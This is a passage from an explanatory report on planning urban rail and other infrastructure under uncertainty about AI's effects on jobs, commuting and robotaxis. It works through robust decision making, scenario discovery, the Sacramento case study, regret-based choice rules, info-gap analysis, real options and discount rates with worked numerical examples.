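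High prices also drive people out, and offices compete with homes for the same land. *How SF's AI Boom Could Sideline Downtown Housing* (Brinklow, 2026) reports that San Francisco officials promise to keep pushing for homes downtown, but that the city also benefits from the taxes offices bring in. If the land goes to offices, more workers will have to live elsewhere and commute.

Leisure is harder to assess, because nobody has yet observed a large working-age population living on income from AI. People who no longer need a job might move somewhere cheap, sunny or close to their families, as some retired people do. Others might stay in cities for the restaurants, theatres and company. Either way, the morning peak would shrink, and more trips would be in the middle of the day and at weekends. That could suit a railway with empty daytime trains, but it would weaken the case for extra tracks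 needed only during the morning peak.

### Self-driving vehicles

Robotaxis now provide evidence on travel, though only on a small scale. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American market, opened its service to the public in its 14th city in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it completed 1.53 million rides in California, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By comparison, San Francisco's Muni transit system carried 158 million passengers in 2024, or roughly 430,000 a day (City of San Francisco, *Mayor Lurie Welcomes Autonomous Vehicles to Market Street*). Only 5 per cent of American adults had ever ridden in a driverless car by February 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*).

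Growth in the number of Waymo trips has slowed. Abdelhalim, in *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, analysed the company's first 13.8 million trips in California and found that the number of trips grew by an average of 15 per cent a month up to December 2025, which would multiply it about fivefold in a year. In the year to September 2026, the number grew by 50 per cent. California regulators have since approved service across 18 counties, including suburbs and rural roads, but the company has said it will expand there gradually.

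The argument for dispersal is that people will accept longer journeys if they can work or sleep on the way. If an hour of riding feels half as burdensome as an hour of driving, a commuter can ride for twice as long with the same total burden. Participants in *Beyond Driving* (2026), a design study, imagined self-driving cars as a restful or productive buffer between parts of their day, but this is weak evidence of where people will buy a house. The average Waymo ride in California rose from 3.93 to 4.25 miles between the second and third quarters of 2026, which is still typical of a city taxi trip.

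Robotaxis could also take passengers from trains and buses. The closest precedent is ride-hailing by Uber and Lyft. Streetsblog SF's *Study* (2019) describes research on 22 American cities which estimated that rail ridership fell by 1.29 per cent a year, and bus ridership by 1.7 per cent, after the services arrived. At that rate, rail would lose a fifth of its passengers in about 17 years. If robotaxis cost less than ride-hailing, they might draw passengers away faster. But robotaxis could also add passengers by bringing people to stations they can't reach on foot. Muni's ridership in San Francisco grew in 2024 while Waymo was expanding, though the system was still recovering from the pandemic.

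The best argument that dense centres will keep their trains is that replacing them with cars would take too much road space. If robotaxis cut the invented city's rail share from 50 to 40 per cent, 60,000 of the 600,000 people who come in each day would switch. Abdelhalim found an average of 1.4 passengers per trip, so they would need about 43,000 cars. A motorway lane carries roughly 2,000 cars an hour, so these cars would fill about 11 lanes over a two-hour peak, not counting any that were empty. According to Hubbard, 47.9 per cent of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no passenger, up from 41.1 per cent in the previous quarter.

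Cars that keep moving need fewer parking spaces, and a city could build homes or offices on the land this frees. So far, though, some of the demand for space has only moved to the street. Waymo's cars spent 3.5 million hours waiting between passengers in California in 2025, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter*.

### Automated construction

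If AI made construction cheaper, it would change where it pays to build, but there is less evidence for this effect than for the others. Brookings researchers quoted in New Geography's *The Geography of Generative AI* judged that generative AI is not equipped for construction or the skilled trades. A large fall in building costs would therefore require capable robots as well as better software.

If robots made construction cheaper, big cities could benefit because towers, tunnels and deep stations would become more affordable. The edge of a city could benefit even more, because land there is cheap and construction makes up more of the price. Suppose a flat in the centre sells for £600,000, of which £250,000 is construction, and a house on the edge sells for £300,000, of which £220,000 is construction. Halving the cost of construction would cut the price of the flat by 21 per cent and that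 of the house by 37 per cent. A city that refuses planning permission would see little of either effect. Falling costs would also give planners a reason to delay building, whichever location benefits.

### From channels to passengers

The planner can now quantify two AI futures for the hypothetical railway. In the first, the centre loses 30 per cent of its jobs and robotaxis take some of the remaining passengers. In the second, the centre gains 15 per cent more jobs and employers require people to come in more often.

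| What changes | Central jobs | Attending | Rail share | Daily rail commuters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 60% | 50% | 300,000 | None |
| Fewer jobs | 700,000 | 60% | 50% | 210,000 | −30% |
| Lower rail share | 1,000,000 | 60% | 40% | 240,000 | −20% |
| Fewer jobs and lower rail share | 700,000 | 60% | 40% | 168,000 | −44% |
| More jobs | 1,150,000 | 60% | 50% | 345,000 | +15% |
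| Higher attendance | 1,000,000 | 70% | 50% | 350,000 | +17% |
| More jobs and higher attendance | 1,150,000 | 70% | 50% | 402,500 | +34% |

The number of jobs affects the result most. Varying it alone changes the number of rail commuters from 210,000 to 345,000, a spread of 135,000, compared with 60,000 for rail share and 50,000 for attendance. This ranking depends on the ranges the planner chose, because a 10 per cent cut in any of the three quantities removes 10 per cent of the passengers. Attendance seems to matter least partly because its range only includes increases. If it could also fall to 41 per cent, the level for Americans with graduate degrees in 2020, the railway would carry 205,000 people at that level and attendance would have the widest spread.

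The job figures also assume that city centres will fare differently from the country as a whole. Participation in the mass-exit future is 45.5 per cent instead of 59, so the labour force would be about 23 per cent smaller if the population stayed the same. A 30 per cent loss in the centre assumes that office districts do worse than that, as the exposure studies suggest they might. The best national future adds only about 3 per cent, so most of a 15 per cent gain would have to come from population growth or from other places, and very few cities can expect to attract growth the way San Francisco has.

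Changing one quantity at a time shows a planner which assumption deserves more research. It can't show how bad or good things might get, because the quantities affect each other. If the centre loses 30 per cent of its jobs, 90,000 fewer people will travel there by car, bus or other means, which frees road space and makes it easier for robotaxis to take rail passengers. In a boom the roads fill up, and rail is more likely to keep its share. Extreme results are therefore more plausible than if jobs and rail share moved independently.

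Other links narrow the range of outcomes. If employers cut jobs but require the remaining staff to come in more often, 700,000 jobs at 70 per cent attendance would produce 245,000 rail commuters, a fall of 18 per cent instead of 30. Households and employers also relocate in response to transport. *A Co-Simulation Platform Coupling Land Use, Transportation, and Building Energy* (2026) cites work by Auld and colleagues in which explicitly modelling those moves changed long-term forecasts of how far people would drive in automated vehicles.

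In some combinations, rail use falls even though employment grows. With 15 per cent more jobs, unchanged attendance and a 40 per cent rail share, the railway carries 276,000 people, fewer than it does today. A planner who correctly predicted the growth in jobs and added platforms to match would have built too many.

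## Stress-testing a plan against many futures

A planner can correctly predict more jobs and still build too many platforms. Robust decision making (RDM) reduces that risk by starting with a proposed project instead of the usual agreed forecast. Planners simulate the project in hundreds or thousands of futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. They want a robust option, one that performs acceptably across many futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

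The method grew out of an argument at the RAND Corporation about what models are for. Marchau and colleagues describe an episode from April 1982, when a British fleet set sail for the Falkland Islands and needed two months to get there. Sceptics at RAND challenged the staff who ran its combat simulations to use that time to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations offered insight, not predictions. RDM's developers later concluded that the sceptics had asked the wrong question, because a simulation that can't predict a war may still help an admiral decide which ships to take.

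Similar advice now appears in work on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using AI forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising a plan around a single scenario. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) names RDM as a way for governments to choose among preparations when they face many AI scenarios with a limited budget.

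### Framing the decision

An RDM analysis usually begins with a meeting where participants fill in a table with four boxes: their goals, their options, the uncertainties they can't control, and the relationships that connect the other three. In the invented city, the goal might be net benefits to residents, and the options might be a metro, a line built in stages, or buses. The uncertainties would include the number of central jobs, attendance, rail's share of commuters, and construction costs. The relationships go into a computer model, which could start by multiplying jobs by attendance and rail share.

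It is better to assess a plan against each of its goals separately. *Transportation Planning for Uncertain Times* (Lempert, Popper and Calvo Hernandez, 2022), a guide for American transport agencies, warns against combining goals into a single score early on. Any set of weights favours somebody's priorities, and a single score makes it hard to see whose.

Choosing the range for each uncertainty matters at least as much as building the model. The same guide quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who said the American government expected trouble before Pearl Harbor but "just expected wrong." A planner can use the five employment futures to set the range for workforce size, and the experience of 2020 to set a low end for attendance.

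### Running the futures

Each future is one combination of values for the uncertainties. Testing five values for each of seven uncertainties would take 5⁷, or 78,125, runs, so analysts usually draw a sample that covers the ranges. The number of futures they need varies a lot. For a water-quality plan in Los Angeles, analysts used 282, combining 47 climate projections with six land-use projections.

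Most cities' travel models are too slow even for that. Planners can instead run the slow model a limited number of times and fit a fast approximation to the results. TransLink, Vancouver's transport authority, did this during the pandemic and produced 5,000 runs. Lempert and colleagues report that, in the runs without a vaccine, people's willingness to share rides most influenced the number of transit trips, while remote work and study most influenced road speeds in the evening peak. Such rankings apply only to the ranges tested.

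An RDM analyst runs a model thousands of times to find out how wrong the assumed probabilities would have to be before a different option became the better choice. The runs alone do not make an analysis RDM, because an analyst could also use them for a conventional forecast by attaching a trusted probability to each run, calculating the average result of each option and recommending the option with the highest average.

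### Finding the conditions that cause failure

A database of 10,000 results is of little use to a minister, so the next step, scenario discovery, reduces it to a short description of the futures in which the plan fails. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), which applies the technique to green space and stress in Copenhagen, treats it as a search for the combinations of inputs that make a policy underperform its alternatives.

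The usual algorithm is the patient rule induction method, or PRIM. Suppose the metro fails in 300 of 1,000 futures. PRIM starts with a box containing all of them, so 30 per cent of the futures in the box are failures. It then tries cutting a thin slice, perhaps 5 per cent of the futures, from each end of each uncertainty's range:

- Cutting the 50 futures with the most central jobs removes only 2 failures, leaving 298 in 950, or 31.4 per cent.
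- Cutting the 50 futures with the highest attendance removes 8 failures, leaving 292 in 950, or 30.7 per cent.

If no other slice does better, the algorithm makes the cut on jobs and repeats the process on the smaller box. It is "patient" in that each slice is thin, so one bad cut does little damage. After many rounds the box might contain only futures with fewer than 880,000 central jobs and attendance below 55 per cent. If 221 of the 260 futures in that box are failures, its density is 85 per cent. Those 221 are out of 300 failures originally, so its coverage is 74 per cent.

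Further cuts would raise the density but lower the coverage, and each new condition would make the result harder to explain, so the analyst chooses where to stop. To find a different cause of failure, the analyst can set aside the futures in the first box and run the algorithm on the rest.

PRIM's boxes have straight sides, but the boundary between success and failure in the invented city is curved because passenger numbers are the product of three quantities. Any box will therefore misclassify some futures near the boundary. The planner can reduce this error by giving the algorithm the product as an extra variable. Another option is a classification tree, which repeatedly splits the futures into two groups.

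### Revising the plan and showing the trade-offs

Designers use the failure conditions to decide what to fix. If the metro fails when central jobs and attendance are both low, they could route it past more homes and hospitals, or build one section and keep the land for the next. Either change costs money, and postponing a section also delays its benefits. The analysts then test the revised plan against the same futures and look for remaining failures.

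An early RDM study of climate policy, described by Marchau and colleagues, illustrates the final steps. It compared a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax plus subsidies for cleaner technology in 1,611 futures. The combination did better unless climate damage was small and new technology spread easily. The analysts made a chart with the probabilities of those two conditions as its axes and marked which policy was better at each point. Readers could find their own beliefs on the chart and see which policy those beliefs supported.

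The analysts had looked closely at only six of the model's 30 uncertain inputs, so they also used a search algorithm to look through the others for futures that contradicted their conclusion. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found no plausible counterexample. A planner who has settled on a metro would benefit from doing the same, because people rarely look hard for reasons to abandon a project they have just designed.

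### The Sacramento study

*Meeting Climate, Mobility, and Equity Goals in Transportation Planning Under Wide-Ranging Scenarios* (Lempert, Syme and colleagues, 2020) applied RDM to the 2016 transport and land-use plan for California's Sacramento region. The regional council had prepared the plan in the conventional way, by forecasting population, jobs and revenue for 2036, comparing three patterns of development under that forecast, and choosing one with more compact housing and more growth near frequent transit.

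*Sacramento Area Council of Governments Peer Review* (Smith, 2019) gives the values for the study's four goals. Greenhouse gas emissions from passenger vehicles had to stay below 16,400 tonnes a day, and below 13,100 tonnes under the narrower accounting of a state law. Residents had to make at least 11.8 million trips a day, including 3.75 million by people on low and middle incomes.

The council's own travel model was too slow, so the analysts built a much simpler one that divided residents into 450 groups by age, income, housing density and distance from transit. They ran it in 10,000 futures that varied seven uncertainties. Scenario discovery found that four of these separated success from failure:

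| Uncertainty in 2036 | Plan's assumption | Range tested | Needed to meet every goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol price per gallon | $4.70 | $1 to $8 | Below $4.70 |
| Fuel efficiency of petrol cars, miles per gallon | 28.2 | 15 to 50 | Above 22 |
| Growth in regional employment | 49% | 21% to 61% | 40% to 55% |
| Fall in driving when its cost rises 1% | 0.24% | 0.026% to 0.762% | More than 0.17% |

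The remaining three made less difference: the share of electric and plug-in cars, the effect of economic growth on driving, and whether millennials, as they aged, would keep driving less than their elders.

The plan met all its goals in only 12 per cent of the futures. McCahill reports in *Planning for an uncertain future* that it met the state law's emissions target in about 80 per cent of them but the mobility goal in only about 30 per cent. The two goals often conflicted, because people who travel more usually also emit more. Expensive petrol threatened mobility, while inefficient cars or very fast job growth threatened emissions. The analysts also tested responses and found that, in futures with inefficient cars, policies to promote electric vehicles could double the share in which the plan met its goals, though only to about 5 per cent.

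The 12 per cent figure looks so bad partly because of how the analysts defined success. They set each goal at the level the council's own forecast had produced, so the plan had almost no margin. A petrol price even slightly above the forecast put the mobility goal at risk. A council that would accept 3 per cent fewer trips than planned should test against that lower figure, which would probably give a more useful answer.

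Modellers from other agencies who reviewed the work thought it was a positive step but noted that the simple model had no road network and little geographic detail. They also suggested that a region of Sacramento's size might need separate employment forecasts for its parts. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that they calibrated their model to a single run of the council's model. The study is therefore better evidence about which assumptions the plan relied on than about how many trips people will make in 2036. According to the American Planning Association's summary of the study, *A Framework to Strengthen Transportation Planning*, the analysts recommend running RDM alongside existing forecasts, which few transport agencies have yet tried.

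The study's seven uncertainties did not include AI. Employment in the region grew by at least 21 per cent in every future it tested, so none resembled the mass-exit future, in which the labour force shrinks. The study followed the RDM method properly, but its range for employment was still too narrow, judged by the AI forecasts of 2026.

### Choosing between a metro, a staged line and buses

Even a good stress test leaves the planner with a choice. Suppose the invented city has grouped its runs into four futures. AI changes little in the first, draws jobs into the centre in the second, removes office jobs in the third and spreads people and work across the region in the fourth. The net benefits, in billions of pounds, are:

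| Option | Slow change | Concentration | Fewer office jobs | Dispersal | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full metro | +3 | +9 | −5 | −6 | 6 |
| Staged line | +2 | +6 | −2 | −3 | 3 |
| Buses | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Regret is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best option for that future:

regret = best net benefit in that future − net benefit of the chosen option

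If the city buys buses and jobs then concentrate in the centre, it gains £1 billion when the metro would have brought £9 billion, a regret of £8 billion. If it builds the metro and people disperse, it loses £6 billion when buses would have broken even.

Marchau and colleagues describe several standard rules for choosing without probabilities, and they do not agree here:

| Rule | How it works | Choice |
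|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome (Wald) | Pick the option whose worst result is least bad | Buses |
| Minimax regret (Savage) | Pick the option whose largest regret is smallest | Staged line |
| Equal weights (Laplace) | Average across the futures | Staged line, at £0.75 billion |
| Optimism weight (Hurwicz) | Give weight *a* to the best result and the rest to the worst | Buses if *a* is below 37.5%, metro if it is above 50%, otherwise the staged line |
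| Domain criterion | Pick the option that is best in the most futures | Tie between metro and buses |

The worst-outcome rule ignores the £9 billion that the metro might bring, which is hard to defend in a growing city. Minimax regret counts a missed opportunity as heavily as a loss, so it suits a planner who worries about both building a railway that stays empty and failing to build one that is needed. The domain criterion has the oddest result, because it ignores the fact that the staged line, though never the best option, is never a terrible one.

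Probabilities can also help, even if nobody trusts a particular set. Let *p* be the probability of concentration, and let the other three futures share the rest equally. The expected net benefits are:

- metro: 9*p* − 8(1 − *p*)/3
- staged line: 6*p* − (1 − *p*)
- buses: *p* + (1 − *p*)/3

The break-even values of *p* are about 21 and 36 per cent. Buses have the highest expected value below that range, the staged line within it, and the metro above it. Council members don't have to agree on whether *p* is 25 or 33 per cent, because the staged line has the highest expected value in both cases.

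The evidence that jobs will concentrate is weak for cities without AI companies. Whether this favours buses depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other futures. If concentration has a probability of 15 per cent, slow change 65 per cent and the two bad futures 10 per cent each, the metro has the highest expected value at £2.2 billion, compared with £1.7 billion for the staged line and £0.8 billion for buses. A planner should therefore vary this division as well as *p* before presenting a threshold.

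### How wrong can the forecast be?

Info-gap analysis, a method that Yakov Ben-Haim developed at the Technion in Israel, tests a plan without a list of futures or any probabilities. The planner starts from the best available forecast, decides what result would be acceptable, and calculates how large an error the plan could withstand:

robustness = the largest forecast error at which the result is still acceptable

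Suppose the invented city's central forecast is slow change. The metro would bring £18 billion of benefits for £15 billion of costs, the staged line £11 billion for £9 billion, and the buses £3 billion for £2 billion. If benefits rise and fall in proportion to passenger numbers, the metro would still break even with about 17 per cent fewer passengers than forecast, the staged line with 18 per cent fewer and the buses with 33 per cent fewer. The 20 per cent loss of rail commuters to robotaxis would push either railway's benefits below its costs.

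The ranking changes if the city raises its target to a net benefit of at least £1.5 billion. The metro can then withstand a shortfall of 8 per cent and the staged line only about 5 per cent. Buses can't reach that target even if the forecast is exactly right, so they are robust only when the target is low.

Info-gap analysis is quick and needs little beyond a project's existing forecast. For AI, though, that forecast may be a poor point to measure from. The method also doesn't estimate how likely a 17 per cent shortfall is. It works well as a first check on an existing plan, but less well for choosing between plans for a world that nobody has forecast.

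### How the list of options affects the answer

Regret compares each option with the best alternative, so adding or removing an alternative can change the choice between two others. If the city removes buses from the comparison, the metro and the staged line tie, each with a largest regret of £3 billion. A contractor might instead propose a grander metro with more tunnels, which would bring +2, +15, −9 and −10. Nobody would choose it, because its largest regret is £10 billion, but it would raise the staged line's regret in concentration to £9 billion. The ordinary metro's largest regret would stay at £6 billion, making it the minimax regret choice.

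Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, warn that firms competing for public money could exploit this. They also prove that no continuous rule based on regret can avoid the problem unless it amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Measuring regret against the median option in each future, instead of the best one, partly remedies the problem by limiting how far a single exaggerated proposal can shift the result. With the grander metro on the list, the ordinary metro and the staged line tie under this rule, however large the benefits the contractor claims.

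The rule can also give odd results for a programme of several projects. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner considers two identical projects, each of which costs 3 units in one future and avoids a cost of 4 in the other. Either project passes on its own, because the largest regret is 3 if it is built and 4 if it is not. When the planner considers both projects together, the largest regret is 6 for building both and 4 for building just one, so a planner following the rule would build only one. A transport ministry that appraises its lines one by one could therefore approve a programme that it would reject as a whole.

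A planner can guard against most of this by publishing the full table of results, fixing the list of options before calculating regret, and checking whether the choice stays the same when each of the other options is removed in turn.

### Hidden probabilities

The choice of which futures to include matters just as much. When a planner has one quantity to choose, such as how much generating capacity to buy, minimax regret typically depends on only two futures, one where a shortage is expensive and one where a surplus is. The chosen amount gives equal regret in both, and the futures in between don't affect it. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, proves this for the usual bowl-shaped cost curves.

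The company that operated Britain's electricity system used this rule. For the winter of 2019–20 it considered five main scenarios and 14 minor variations, valuing each megawatt-hour of unmet demand at £17,000 and each megawatt of new capacity at £49,000. Anderson and Zachary showed that just two of these 19 futures, both extreme and both minor variations, determined the answer of 47.8 gigawatts. The operator examined the issue in 2017 and found that year's recommendation sound, but in 2021 a government-appointed panel was still concerned about how extreme the two deciding futures were. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who use this rule to avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up with an equally arbitrary choice of a few futures.

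Averages have the same weakness. If the city merges its two bad futures into one, with net benefits halfway between theirs, the equally weighted average is now £2.2 billion for the metro and £1.8 billion for the staged line. The preferred option changes from the staged line to the metro, although nobody has learned anything about AI, because the bad futures' share of the total weight falls from half to a third.

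Large samples do not solve this. Smith points out that Sacramento's 12 per cent is not a probability, because the analysts never said how likely each future was. The figure also depends on the ranges they chose. If the 10,000 futures were spread evenly across those ranges, the four conditions for success would cover about 13 per cent of them, close to the reported 12. If the analysts had stopped at a petrol price of $6 instead of $8, the share would have been about 18 per cent for the same plan.

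RDM's defenders can fairly reply that the share of successful futures was never the main result. The condition that employment growth must stay between 40 and 55 per cent depends much less on how many futures fall outside that range. Planners should publish such conditions first and treat the share of successful futures as a rough measure at most.

### When an extreme AI future dominates

AI makes this problem worse because somebody can always propose a more extreme future. If planners add one in which almost nobody commutes, the metro loses its entire cost of £15 billion and the staged line, assuming the city has finished both stages, loses its entire £9 billion. The buses break even because the city can stop running them. The staged line's largest regret rises to £9 billion, above the buses' £8 billion, so the minimax regret choice switches from the staged line to the buses, however unlikely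 the new future is.

One reply is to rank futures by likelihood without giving them exact probabilities. Anderson and Zachary suggest linking each extreme future to a milder one that must be at least as likely. If the collapse in commuting is no more likely than ordinary dispersal, the worst case for the staged line is a 50% chance of each, with an expected regret of £6 billion. The worst-case figure is still £8 billion for buses, and it is £10.5 billion for the metro. The staged line again has the lowest figure, and the extreme future still gets some weight.

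RDM analysts often instead count the futures in which an option's regret stays below a limit. This keeps one disastrous future from determining the choice, but analysts then have to justify the limit. In the original four futures, the staged line does best with a limit of £3 billion, since its regret stays below that in all four. If the limit is £2 billion, buses do best, passing in three.

The most informative reply is to calculate break-even probabilities, although they don't always justify ignoring the extreme future. If the original four futures share the remaining probability equally, buses overtake the staged line once the collapse in commuting has a probability above 2.7 per cent. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid AI progress a 14 per cent chance, and gave labour force participation a one-in-seven chance of falling below 45 per cent if that happened. Together,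 these imply a 2 per cent chance of participation falling that low through rapid progress, before counting any slower route to the same result. Low participation is not the same as a collapse in commuting, but these numbers are too close to the break-even probability for a planner to dismiss the extreme future.

The threshold is low partly because the staged line was only £0.25 billion better than buses on average, so a small chance of a £9 billion loss is enough to reverse their ranking. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* recommends judging preparations by their value across many futures and by whether they offer cheap protection against the most severe ones. A clause in the construction contract that let the city stop after spending £4 billion could limit the loss. If the city used it in time, the break-even probability would rise from 2.7 to about 6 per cent.

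## Building in stages, waiting, and the discount rate

A real option is the ability, but not the duty, to expand, delay, convert or abandon a physical investment later. A contract clause that lets a city stop building a railway is one example. The idea comes from finance, where traders pay for the right to buy a share at a set price and let that right lapse if the price falls. Planners usually have to buy steel, concrete or land to create an option. They do this before they know whether they will use the option, so they need a way to work out what it is worth.

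### Options in steel and land

Each kind of option depends on something that designers or lawyers do at the start:

| Option | What creates it | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Expand | Foundations or columns strong enough for another floor or deck | AI draws jobs into the centre |
| Delay | Land that the city buys or protects now | Demand or building costs will soon be clearer |
| Convert | Level floors, high ceilings and windows close to every part of the floor | Offices empty while people still need homes |
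| Abandon | Break clauses, short leases and equipment that the owner can resell | Commuting collapses |

Some of these features are almost impossible to add later. A garage with sloping floors will never make good flats, for example.

*Real Options by Spreadsheet* (de Neufville, Scholtes and Wang, 2006) describes how the Portuguese government spent considerably more on steel, construction and access for Lisbon's bridge over the mouth of the Tagus so that it could one day carry trains on a second deck. Engineers used that option many years later, when they added the railway and connected it efficiently to the city's network. If Lisbon had never wanted the trains, the extra steel would have been what course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call "money down the drain".

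A planner can often test such a feature with simple arithmetic. Suppose that strengthening a bridge costs £50 million now and would save £300 million if a second deck is needed in 20 years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, that saving is worth £166 million today, so the strengthening is worthwhile if the chance of needing the deck is above 30 per cent. At 8 per cent, the saving is worth £64 million and the chance would have to be above 78 per cent. A high discount rate therefore favours postponing the second deck but also makes it harder to justify preparing for it.

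### The parking garage

Most projects have more than two possible outcomes, so the planner has to simulate them. The value of flexibility is the expected net present value of the flexible design minus that of the best fixed design. The standard worked example is a multistorey garage, which de Neufville and colleagues based loosely on one at the Bluewater shopping centre in England.

Each level of the garage holds 200 cars. The owner expects to need 750 spaces on opening day and another 750 ten years later. A space in use earns $10,000 a year, every space costs $2,000 a year to run, and the land costs $3.6 million a year. Construction starts at $16,000 a space and gets more expensive on higher levels. The discount rate is 12 per cent.

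If the demand forecast is exactly right, the best garage design has six levels and a net present value of $6.24 million. But when de Neufville and colleagues simulated 2,000 futures, with demand up to 50 per cent above or below the forecast, that design's average value fell to $2.87 million. Demand was as likely to be high as low, but a full garage can't take more cars, so high demand added little value, while low demand left the owner paying for empty floors.

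The flexible design starts with four levels, on columns strong enough to carry more. The stronger columns add 5 per cent to the initial construction cost, or about $0.7 million. In the simulation, the owner added a level whenever demand had exceeded capacity for two years in a row.

| $ million | Six levels, fixed | Four levels, strong columns |
|---|---|---|
| Initial investment | 22.74 | 14.48 |
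| Expected net present value | 2.87 | 5.12 |
| Worst result, ignoring the most extreme runs | −24.68 | −12.62 |
| Best result, ignoring the most extreme runs | 13.78 | 14.80 |

The flexible garage is worth $2.25 million more on average. Building smaller would add very little of this by itself, because the best fixed design in the simulation had five levels and was worth only $2.94 million.

Public works would usually gain less from staging than this garage does. Postponing a cost by ten years cuts its present value by 68 per cent at the garage's discount rate of 12 per cent, but by only 26 per cent at a rate of 3 per cent. An owner can also add a parking level fairly quickly, while the second half of a metro might take a decade.

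The other limitation is that strong columns help only if demand grows. If self-driving cars emptied the garage, its owner would have paid for the wrong option, and level floors, which make a garage easier to convert to other uses, would have been more useful. A planner therefore has to choose which options to buy by considering the futures in which the plan fails.

### Waiting to replace a tunnel

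Delay looks like the cheapest option, because the planner only has to do nothing. Suppose the invented city has an ageing rail tunnel that would cost £10 billion to replace. A new one would bring benefits worth £18 billion if the centre keeps its jobs and £4 billion if AI empties the offices, and the two cases are equally likely. In billions of pounds, building now is worth:

0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 4 − 10 = 1

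If the city waits five years and then knows which case it is in, it can build in the high case and close the old tunnel in the low one. At 3 per cent, that is worth:

0.5 × (18 − 10) ÷ 1.03⁵ = 3.45

Keeping the old tunnel running costs 0.3 a year, or 1.37 in present value over the five years. Waiting is therefore worth 2.08, about twice as much as building now.

But the city may still not know after five years. It would then build for the same expected gain of 1, having paid for the old tunnel in the meantime:

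1 ÷ 1.03⁵ − 1.37 = −0.51

If *q* is the chance of learning the answer within five years, waiting wins when:

2.08*q* − 0.51(1 − *q*) > 1, which means *q* above about 58 per cent

Good but inconclusive evidence may not be enough to justify waiting. If the city is sure to receive a forecast after five years, and the forecast is equally reliable in both cases, it must be right at least 82 per cent of the time for waiting to be better than building now. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 0.87, slightly less than building now.

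For AI, a threshold of 58 per cent is hard to meet. Most of the uncertainty that Karger and colleagues found in economists' employment forecasts would remain even if everyone knew how fast AI would improve. A city that waits to see how capable AI becomes could find this out and still know little about future commuting. It would do better to wait for evidence about its own centre, such as whether firms that have adopted AI are renewing their leases. Even lease renewals could mislead it, as the attendance figures of 2020 would have.

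### Waiting for cheaper construction

AI offers another reason to wait, which is that it may make building cheaper. If automation cuts the cost of the tunnel from 10 to 7 within five years, waiting wins even if the city learns nothing about demand:

| Choice | Cost of the new tunnel | Does the city learn which case it is in? | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | No | 1.00 |
| Wait five years | 10 | Yes | 2.08 |
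| Wait five years | 10 | No | −0.51 |
| Wait five years | 7 | No | 2.08 |
| Wait five years | 7 | Yes | 3.37 |

Even with a smaller saving, waiting beats building now once the cost falls below about 8.25, a reduction of 18 per cent in five years. De Neufville and colleagues point out that later builders can also use newer technology and fit the design to what people turn out to need. Engineers designing a tunnel in 2031 could allow for automated vehicles that nobody can specify today.

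Whether costs will fall this much depends largely on robots, and automation won't reduce every cost. If design and site work make up half the cost of the tunnel, and land, materials and moving pipes make up the rest, design and site work would have to become 60 per cent cheaper to bring the total down to 7. In the short run AI may raise costs, because technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres and need some of the same electricians and engineers as the tunnel.

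The 0.3 a year covers only the upkeep of the old tunnel, which passengers must keep using while the city waits. If weekend closures and speed limits cost them another 0.25 a year, building now is better than waiting even if the city is certain to learn the answer, and also if it is certain to get the tunnel for 7.

If robots make building cheap, developers can afford to bid more for sites, so land may get more expensive and the city could lose part of what it saves on construction. It can avoid this by buying the land now and building later, which is worthwhile if land prices rise faster than the discount rate.

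Skills are harder to preserve than land. A contractor that has just finished one tunnel has a trained crew, working machines and engineers who know the local ground. After five years, most of these will have gone elsewhere. If restarting adds 1 to the cost, it eliminates the tunnel's entire expected gain at today's prices and reduces the value of waiting for automation from 2.08 to 1.21. If every city waits for better construction robots, the robots may also take much longer to arrive, because they will presumably improve by working on real projects.

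The last objection is that a city could keep postponing forever, though in principle it shouldn't. Suppose automation does cut costs by 30 per cent every five years. After the first wait, building at a cost of 7 brings an expected gain of 4. Waiting again for a cost of 4.9 would be worth only 3.89, because the next saving is smaller in pounds while the old tunnel costs just as much to run.

Postponing is more dangerous when the savings don't arrive, because the city then faces the same choice again and the argument for waiting sounds as good as it did the first time. Two waits without savings would turn a gain of 1 into a loss of about 1.8. Officials who postpone a project should therefore write down what saving they expect, by what date, and what they will do if it doesn't appear. They can also use the time to buy the land, survey the ground and obtain permission, which costs fairly little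 and shortens the lead time if they do build.

### Why fast growth could raise interest rates

All of these results depend on the discount rate, and AI could change that as well. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would rise sharply if investors expected transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. Fear that AI will kill everyone also raises rates, because people who don't expect to be alive have no reason to save.

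The simplest version of the argument is an equation called the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *g* ÷ *σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how impatient people are, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *σ* is how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. With *ρ* at 1 per cent and *σ* at 1, growth of 1 per cent gives an interest rate of 2 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent, which some economists think AI could bring if it automated all work, gives 31 per cent.

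Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts from 89 countries. Real rates were higher when forecasters expected faster growth. This supports the direction of the effect, but no forecasters expected growth close to 30 per cent, so the size of the effect at that rate is an extrapolation.

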